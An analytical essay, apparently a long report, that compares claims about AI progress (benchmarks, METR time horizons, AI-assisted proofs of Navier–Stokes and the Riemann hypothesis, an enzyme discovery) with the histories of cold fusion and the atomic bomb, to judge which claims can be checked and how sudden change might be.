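The group also counted neutrons instead of relying on heat, according to EE Power's *Amid Skepticism, Cold Fusion Experiments Heat Up Again*. At the usual energy per reaction, a billionth of a watt means about 1,700 reactions a second, which a neutron detector can register although the heat would be far too small to notice. The result doesn't support Pons and Fleischmann's claims, but in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* the science writer Philip Ball calls the team vindicated, by which he means that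 the behaviour of hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying whether or not it led to fusion.

### What gave the claim away

Four tests did most of the work in exposing the 1989 claim, and none of them is specific to physics:

- Independent replication: do other people get the same result with their own equipment?
- Other predicted signals: if the effect is real, what else should appear, and does it?
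- Better measurement: does the effect become larger or clearer as instruments improve, or does it shrink towards nothing?
- Access: can outsiders examine the original apparatus?

A result can be well established before anyone has a theory to explain it. In 1986 physicists discovered that some ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than existing theory could explain. Other laboratories repeated the result reliably, and physicists accepted it without an explanation. Similarly, as Evans points out, nobody knows why large language models work as well as they do. That is a good reason to be unsure how far they can improve, but not to doubt their present abilities.

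### Abilities that outsiders can check

Much of what AI can do passes these tests easily. Someone who doubts that a language model can translate a letter can give it one and show the result to a bilingual friend. A programmer can check a model's code by running it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so sceptics can run the models themselves, which is far more access than Pons and Fleischmann's critics had. Whether firms have found good uses for these abilities is a separate question.

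Outside bodies also measure AI models on tests that AI companies do not control. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, the reasoning test that Newport's readers argued about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of about 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. In September it measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the same day it also measured 99.9% using features that OpenAI had designed to help its model manage long tasks. The reader who said that models had completely solved the test was probably thinking of this higher score. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. The gap is a reason to check how a score was obtained before quoting it, but even 62.7% is a very large rise in six months.

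### Faulty instruments

Other measurements of AI are less trustworthy. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, which companies long used to advertise their coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

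Faulty tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out. The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are defective. A score well above 84% is therefore somewhat suspicious, because a model may have to guess or remember an arbitrary detail to pass a faulty test.

This resembles the Georgia detectors that registered warmth as neutrons, but that result disappeared once the team understood its detector. If SWE-bench disappeared, programmers would still be using AI models on their own code, which no benchmark includes.

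METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction hardly affects the trend, because a 20% cut would still leave Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, more than four times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

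In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot measure anything above 16 hours reliably. The evidence supports a rise to about that level, but not a precise figure of, say, 40 hours, so the newest points on the chart are not exact values. Cold fusion looked less impressive as the instruments improved, whereas METR needs longer tasks because the models have become too capable for the old ones.

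### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the cleanest test of whether AI results are real, because a proof is either valid or not. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

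OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result can no longer accurately be called unverified, although its announcement resembled the cold fusion announcement in Utah. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, criticized the company for announcing the result on a call with reporters before outsiders could examine it. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to a paper and to a Lean version of the proof that a computer can check. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but complained that it was nearly unreadable and had taught them very little.

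A newer result on the same problem still lacks outside confirmation. The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid that an outside force sets in motion. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted that their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they had not released, and the newspaper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* added that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. For now it is reasonable to treat it as a serious claim by competent people, as physicists might have treated the Utah claim in its first week.

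Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced the same day, is in a much stronger position. A Lean check shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times wrote that no outsider had reported doing so. But International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organizations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics, jointly certified the proof on 21 November. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof.

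Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof could now be wrong only if every checking program had an undetected bug. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof. Outsiders confirmed the whole argument in about a day without having to understand the ideas or trust Anthropic, whereas Pons and Fleischmann never got nearly as good a confirmation of cold fusion.

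The result also grew over time. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a particular function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the whole hypothesis, but had raised the figure to 67.2% in the process. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had proved it for all of them.

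### Who made the discovery?

A result can be genuine even if the story of how the machine found it is exaggerated. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He used an internal version of Claude, so other mathematicians can check the proof but cannot repeat the discovery.

The same gap appears in the September dispute over Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it ran up to 10,000 AI agents for about 88 hours. Buckmaster says the company started only after hearing about his work with Alpöge, which the two had developed partly with OpenAI's own coding tool. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents saw that work before it was released, but could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot determine how much this mattered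 because they cannot inspect the training data.

A similar dispute in biology followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company told Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Amodei wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism.

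The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published, but they had used Claude for three of those years and shared key findings with it. Mestre fears that Anthropic may have used these findings to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them.

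If Mestre is right that he found essentially the same enzyme system, that is good evidence that the system exists, because two groups have now reported it. But it weakens the claim that Claude discovered the system unaided. Anthropic could better support that claim by letting outsiders inspect the model's training data, or by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's project began. The evidence that the system could lead to a gene-editing tool is even weaker, because nobody has established what the system does and Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

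The weak point in the 2026 results is usually the account of how independently the AI worked. That matters a good deal to anyone asking whether AI could do research with little human help, but it gives no reason to doubt that the proofs are valid or that the enzymes are real.

### Real technology, wrong date

AI has disappointed people many times, but seldom in the way that cold fusion did. Evans describes waves of excitement since 1946, each followed by an "AI winter" when the method of the day stopped yielding progress. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One, XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company millions of dollars a year.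 But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed outside their narrow fields, and the boom collapsed late in the decade.

XCON worked, as anyone at the company could see. But people were wrong to think that a few more years of the same method would produce a general intelligence. Evans says such systems usually turned out to be "just more software", though he acknowledges that some failed.

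Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined to ensure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. The cars could already drive themselves on ordinary roads, so they would have passed all four tests. Rare situations, such as an unusual roadworks layout or a confused pedestrian, took much longer to master than common ones. Teenagers were still learning to drive in 2025, although by then Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, was carrying passengers without drivers in several American cities.

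Replication does not protect against this kind of error. A forecaster also needs some idea of how much difficulty remains, and can learn little about that from a demonstration. Evans illustrates this with the Apollo programme. Its engineers knew how far away the Moon was and could calculate how much fuel they needed, while AI developers can see their rocket going up but do not know how far it has to go.

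Minsky overestimated a real technology, but ignorance can also lead people to underestimate one. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of the year. These forecasters expected too little. Someone who remembers only the AI winters will correct for excessive optimism and overlook this error.

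### Genuine results without general intelligence

Marcus's objection, that success on individual tasks does not amount to general intelligence, still stands even if all these results are genuine. *Understanding AI* similarly suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract fields, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

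This might happen because answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a model can propose thousands of bad arguments and keep the one that the proof checker Lean accepts. Programmers can often do something similar by running tests on their code. Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. A wedding planner can't test plans by holding the same wedding a thousand times. If easy and exact checking explains most of the recent progress, then progress should be fast in mathematics and programming and much slower elsewhere.

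The enzyme case fits this prediction fairly well. The agents searched the database in 21 hours, but finding out what the enzymes do takes slow laboratory work. The case isn't decisive, because human biologists have to wait for the same experiments. Translation fits less well, because models have improved greatly at it since Ng's 2015 interview even though no program can certify that a translation is good.

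Chess is probably the best precedent for the sceptics. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play it at the highest level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and the win was genuine, but the machine could do nothing else. Yudkowsky now says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. A sceptic can answer that people were wrong about what chess required and may be wrong about the Riemann hypothesis too.

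The comparison with chess is weak, however, because Deep Blue was built for one game, while versions of Claude have worked on number theory, searched viral DNA and written ordinary software. A sceptic has to argue that this range of work still leaves out something essential, such as pursuing a vague goal for months or noticing that a plan has stopped making sense. That may well be true. One test would be to give a model a job whose results can't be checked automatically, such as running a small laboratory for half a year, and have people who don't work for its developer judge how it did.

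## The atomic bomb before 1945: what experts foresaw and when

Preparing for a technology includes judging claims that outsiders cannot yet check because nobody has built it. Physicists made such claims about atomic energy for twelve years before the first bomb. Some eminent scientists dismissed the bomb, and in 1933 they had good reasons, but by 1940 a few of their colleagues had worked out roughly how to build one. People who cite the bomb in arguments about AI often remember only the dismissals.

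### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was discussing a particular method. Physicists had recently begun to split light nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. A successful hit released more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method, and one newspaper reported that he limited his claim to the means and knowledge then available.

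Rutherford may have been less confident than he sounded when he played down atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that he foresaw a dreadful weapon and was trying to postpone it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), finds some support for this, because Rutherford privately warned the British government that nuclear energy might one day decide wars. Ord adds that Rutherford's public statements were a poor guide whatever he privately believed.

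Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper and was irritated by it. That day or soon afterwards, he thought of using neutrons. They have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on in a nuclear *chain reaction*. A large enough lump of the element would produce power on an industrial scale or explode.

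Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, examines the patent that Szilard applied for in 1934. One of its main examples passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium:

- carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron
- beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

The double neutron was hypothetical. Even if the scheme had worked, each step would have triggered only one more, so the reaction would not have grown. In another example, beryllium releases two ordinary neutrons, but this reaction uses up 1.67 MeV instead of supplying energy. Wellerstein concludes that dismissing the patent was reasonable at the time, which seems right. Szilard's principle was good, but most of his details were wrong and no experiment supported them.

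The more important mistake came in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Physicists were therefore producing the reaction Szilard needed for four years before anyone recognized it.

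Francis Aston, a Cambridge chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the masses of atoms, made a better public forecast than Rutherford. In a 1936 lecture he said he had no doubt that people would one day release the energy of the nucleus and that nobody could prevent it. He could only hope they would not use it entirely for blowing up their neighbours. But Aston gave neither a method nor a date, so a government that believed him would not have known when to act.

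### Fission

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split, which Frisch called *fission*. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of a chain reaction within about a week.

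The main uncertainty was now how many neutrons each fission released, which physicists could measure. A chain reaction needs each fission to cause at least one more on average, so each must release more than one neutron to allow for losses. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published an estimate of 3.5; the modern figure is about 2.5. Either was enough for a chain reaction in principle, but nobody yet knew how many neutrons would escape or be lost to other reactions.

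Experts still disagreed about what to do. Fermi, who at first put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers called it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety researchers called it conservative to assume that progress would be faster. Fermi's rule works well for deciding what to publish as established science, but Szilard's is better for deciding what to guard against.

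A bomb also seemed impractical to build. The *critical mass* is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, and separating it is extremely hard. Niels Bohr, probably the most respected physicist alive after Einstein, said it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

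### A public reassurance and a secret calculation

In May 1940 *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article by J. Harrington reassuring readers who feared that uranium experiments might blow up New York. Harrington's evidence was a French experiment with a large mass of uranium under water, in which the neutrons moved too fast to split many more nuclei, so the reaction died out. The French team warned that this result might apply only to their apparatus, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

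Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen* uses the article to criticize similar reassurances about AI. An experiment like the French one is reassuring only if nobody can change its conditions or if its result extends smoothly to other conditions. Neither was true of uranium. Engineers could slow the neutrons with a *moderator* such as graphite, which makes a reactor possible, or use nearly pure uranium-235, which fast neutrons split well enough for a bomb. Sandberg adds that an impossibility must also be relevant to the danger. Even if AI always makes some mistakes, it could still be dangerous, just as people who make mistakes can be.

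His criticism applies to anyone who infers from the weaknesses of today's language models that no AI could be dangerous, but not to Newport's narrower claim that these particular models will not lead to superintelligence. It also gives no reason to think somebody will find the AI equivalent of uranium-235.

Two refugees in Birmingham had already found a way round the French result three months before the article appeared. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls asked how much nearly pure uranium-235 a bomb would need if fast neutrons did the work. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

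1. A neutron travels some average distance through the metal before it hits a nucleus. This distance is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre and σ, the *cross-section*, is the effective target area of one nucleus.
2. Fission produces neutrons throughout a sphere of metal, but they escape only through its surface. A larger sphere therefore loses a smaller share of them.
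3. The sphere becomes critical when its radius reaches a certain multiple of the distance in step 1.
4. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the critical mass is proportional to 1/σ³.

The critical mass of uranium-235 varies inversely with the cube of its fission cross-section, so a guess twice the real cross-section gives a critical mass eight times too small. Frisch and Peierls guessed too high and estimated a critical mass of "a pound or two", while the true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. Their conclusion that a bomb was practical still held, because an aircraft could carry even the heavier bomb. In a secret memorandum to the British government, they proposed a bomb with 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which they expected to explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

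Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, notes that the idea of an atomic bomb was a staple of science journalism and science fiction by the early 1940s. But readers of *Scientific American* had no access to the calculation that made it practical. Outsiders could similarly lack key information about AI, because companies test some models internally for months before anyone else can examine them.

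### From the memorandum to the bomb

The British government set up a committee, known as MAUD, to study the memorandum, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. American scientists had gone two years without considering fast neutrons, and thought that reactors were probably feasible but bombs too difficult to be worth the effort. Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States and persuade them himself.

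Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took control of the work. The Manhattan Project received full priority and a military head, General Leslie Groves, in September 1942. On 2 December, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

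Ord compares the MAUD estimates with what happened, and Wellerstein does the same for Bush's estimates in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which the researcher Katja Grace conducted in 2014:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in one bomb | 10 kg (MAUD, 1941) | About 51 kg |
| Explosive yield | 3,600 tons of TNT (MAUD, 1941) | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the uranium-235 plants | $20 million (MAUD, 1941) | At least $870 million |
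| Running cost per uranium bomb | $1.4 million (MAUD, 1941) | About $97 million |
| Cost of the US programme | $400 million (Bush, 1942) | Almost $2 billion |
| First bombs | End of 1944 or start of 1945 (Bush, 1942) | July 1945 |

The estimates of mass and yield were off by a factor of about four or five, and part of the error in mass came from a design that used more than twice the uranium it needed. The cost estimates for uranium-235 were off by a factor of 40 to 70. Physicists had a theory of critical mass, but they had no theory for estimating the cost of a kind of factory that had never been built. Wellerstein thinks Bush's good guess about the date was partly a coincidence, because the project did not go as Bush had planned.

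In his remark about the factory, Bohr correctly judged how much industry a bomb would need, but he had not expected a government to pay for it. When he saw the project, he joked that he had been right. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and used 0.4% of American output in 1944.

Other national programmes gave up on methods that would have worked. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it was a poor moderator. In Chicago, according to the Nuclear Museum, physicists and suppliers had traced a similar problem to boron in the graphite and removed the boron. The Germans instead relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor's uranium and moderator had to be evenly mixed, and wrongly concluded that natural uranium would not work. Ord observes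 that none of these mistakes was hard to correct, but nobody went back to check.

### What Szilard achieved

Szilard is the obvious example for anyone who wants to prepare for a technology that most experts consider remote. In *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Grace examined whether he predicted the bomb years in advance and succeeded in reducing the risk. She did the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), he made several important predictions correctly, but his efforts to act on them had limited or ambiguous results.

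Szilard's patent achieved very little. He offered it to the British War Office, which turned it down, and then to the Admiralty, which agreed in 1936 to keep it secret. In his letter to the Admiralty, quoted in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), he said the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Grace could not establish whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted the government to fund the research.

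Szilard's secrecy campaign of 1939 worked better. He persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but agreed to follow the majority after a long discussion with Szilard and Edward Teller. Joliot-Curie refused, and his second paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office began a project. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

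Ord gives Szilard more credit. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his results on graphite, which probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water. He also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper on what we now call plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. But Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published good measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans did not seem to notice. It is therefore hard to know how much Fermi's silence mattered.

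In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to prepare, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. The letter led to the uranium committee, but Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein believes that a similar committee would have appeared anyway, and that the real turning point was the British report rather than the letter, which popular histories often treat as the start of the Manhattan Project. The spending figures support this view, since the programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

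It is also unclear whether Szilard's success would have made the world safer. He wanted the Allies to have the bomb before Germany did, so he tried to slow Germany's programme and speed up the Allies'. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known this. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan full surrender terms and a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

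The best argument for Szilard's early work is only that it gave him a useful head start. He had thought about chain reactions for five years, so when fission was announced he knew at once which measurement mattered and whom to warn. This was useful even though he had studied the wrong elements and the wrong mechanism, and it took only part of one man's career. The historical case for a large early programme is much weaker, because in 1934 nobody could have known what it should work on.

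### How long would a lead last?

Ord's study also considers a plan to make AI systems more powerful first and work on safety just before they reach general intelligence. The plan requires the leading developer to stay ahead long enough to do the safety work. Ord doubts that the developer could keep its lead that long, because the Soviet Union learned so much from its spies.

John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the material from spies came to 10,000 typewritten pages. The secrecy was also a clue, because Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from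 the journals.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If an AI developer kept its secrets no better than Los Alamos did, its rivals would be close behind and it would have almost no time left for safety. He concludes that work on safety and control has to proceed alongside work on capabilities. He concedes that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they had unusual advantages, such as recruits who believed in communism.

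The Soviet Union had excellent information about the bomb by 1945 but did not test one until 1949, because it also needed uranium, reactors and factories. An AI company that learned a rival's method would similarly need chips and time to train its own model. But if it stole the finished model's weights, it could run a copy almost immediately. Ord's conclusion is therefore stronger if weights leak than if only ideas do. It also assumes that the rivals would keep racing, which they might not if they had agreed on limits.

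### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project did have to answer one safety question before the first test. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. This raised the possibility, described in Cegłowski's talk, that the atmosphere would catch fire. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the atmosphere could not catch fire.

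Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. In outline:

1. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses energy when its electrons give off radiation.
2. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss.
3. Both rates grow with the square of the air's density, so density cancels out and the comparison depends on temperature.
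4. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic.
5. They then worked out a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained, over a wide range of temperatures.

The safety factor always stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV per particle, which corresponds to a temperature far beyond what the bombs of the time could reach. At lower temperatures the margin was much larger. Even so, they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

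Ord is not sure that the scientists handled the risk well. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people checking the danger wanted the bomb to work. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Its designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of the metal in its fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were relying on. A large safety factor protects much better against a wrong number than against a reaction that everyone has overlooked. Ord suggests that a separate team should have tried to prove the bomb unsafe, which would have required few of the project's resources.

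The 1946 report could compare a gain with a loss because physicists knew which processes mattered and could put an upper limit on the dangerous one. Nobody can do either for an AI system, so AI has no comparable calculation.

The nearest equivalent is a *scaling law*, a formula that developers fit to the results of earlier training runs. A common form is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. Developers can use the formula to estimate L before they pay for a large run, and this often works well. But the formula does not predict which abilities the model will have at a given L, or how it will use them. Developers have to test the model or its predecessors to find that out. The argument that the next model will be safe because the last one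 was safe is closer to Harrington's use of the French experiment than to the calculation of 1946.

### The lesson about dismissive experts

Some people who fear superintelligence use this history to argue that experts are easily surprised. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes Fermi's first reaction to Szilard as evidence that even a great expert's intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. Ord argues more cautiously that a strong dismissal by prominent experts is weaker evidence against a technology than people tend to think.

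Ord's version is probably right, but famous cases like the bomb cannot show how much weaker expert dismissal is as evidence. People remember Rutherford's remark because the bomb followed, and forget most of the inventors whom experts rightly rejected. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein wonders whether a visionary is just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". If five dismissed technologies later worked, we would tell the same five stories whether experts had dismissed ten ideas or a thousand.

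A hypothetical example shows what the missing numbers would do. Suppose experts dismiss half of the technologies that arrive within twenty years, and 95% of those that do not. Someone who gave a technology a 20% chance before hearing from the experts would revise it as follows:

- Odds before the dismissal: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after it: 0.25 × (0.50/0.95) ≈ 0.13, or a chance of about 12%

Even if experts dismiss half of the technologies that later arrive, their dismissal of a technology still lowers the estimated chance that it will arrive. It would raise that estimate only if experts dismissed technologies that arrive more often than those that don't, and nobody has shown this. The fact that experts dismissed the bomb is therefore a reason not to treat a dismissal of AI as final, but it is no reason to consider advanced AI more likely.

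The slogan also leaves out the physicists who were right. By 1941 the case for the bomb rested on measured properties of uranium and a theory for calculating the bomb's critical mass and yield. Bush could ask for hundreds of millions of dollars because other physicists could check the calculations. Today's AI developers are better off than Szilard was in 1934 because they have working systems that improve from year to year, but they have nothing like the theory Frisch and Peierls used. A government that waits for a memorandum like theirs before preparing may never receive one, even if AGI is only a few years away.

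## Chain reactions and explosive power: would the change be sudden?

A late warning does less harm if the change is slow, because institutions can adjust after it begins. People who expect advanced AI to arrive abruptly often cite nuclear weapons, and they may be thinking of either of two facts. One is that the most powerful explosives became thousands of times stronger in a single step in 1945. The other is that a lump of uranium goes from nearly inert to explosive when it reaches critical mass. These facts have different causes and support different conclusions about AI.

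### The jump in explosive power

A weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up about three in the 1930s, as Grace (2015) puts it, and about nine thousand a decade later. AI Impacts, the research group where she works, tried to measure how unusual this was. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the *relative effectiveness factor*, which is the weight of TNT that does the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. The calculation goes roughly like this:

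1. Gunpowder had a factor of about 0.5, and in 1940 nobody had yet made an explosive with a factor of 2. Strength had therefore doubled less than twice in about 1,100 years.
2. The Nagasaki bomb had a factor of about 4,500, more than eleven doublings above the best chemical explosive.
3. At one doubling every 600 years or so, eleven doublings would have taken nearly 7,000 years.

AI Impacts calls this a *discontinuity* of about 7,000 years, meaning the bomb arrived that much earlier than the previous trend implied. The number depends on how one draws the trend, but a straight line, or a curve that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

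The jump disappears if we measure cost. AI Impacts estimated what it cost to buy the explosive energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including a share of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |

These figures are rough, and they make chemical explosives look cheaper than they were because they leave out the cost of the rest of the bomb. Still, they don't clearly show that early nuclear weapons delivered more explosive energy per dollar. Nuclear weapons gained that advantage later. By a very approximate estimate, the weapons that the United States planned in 2013 would cost about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

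AI could also jump on one measure but not another. If a model suddenly solved a new class of problems but running it cost more than an expert's salary, researchers would see a discontinuity on their benchmark and employers would hardly notice.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) included the bomb among its 21 case studies. It covered 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that brought at least a century of progress at once and broke clearly with the earlier trend, affecting 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

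That percentage is too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They treat it as a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. That rate is probably too low for a modern field, because all ten jumps except an Egyptian pyramid happened between 1858 and 1987.

Two of the case studies concern AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. One covers the playing strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other covers AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, though only two years of earlier competition results were available for comparison.

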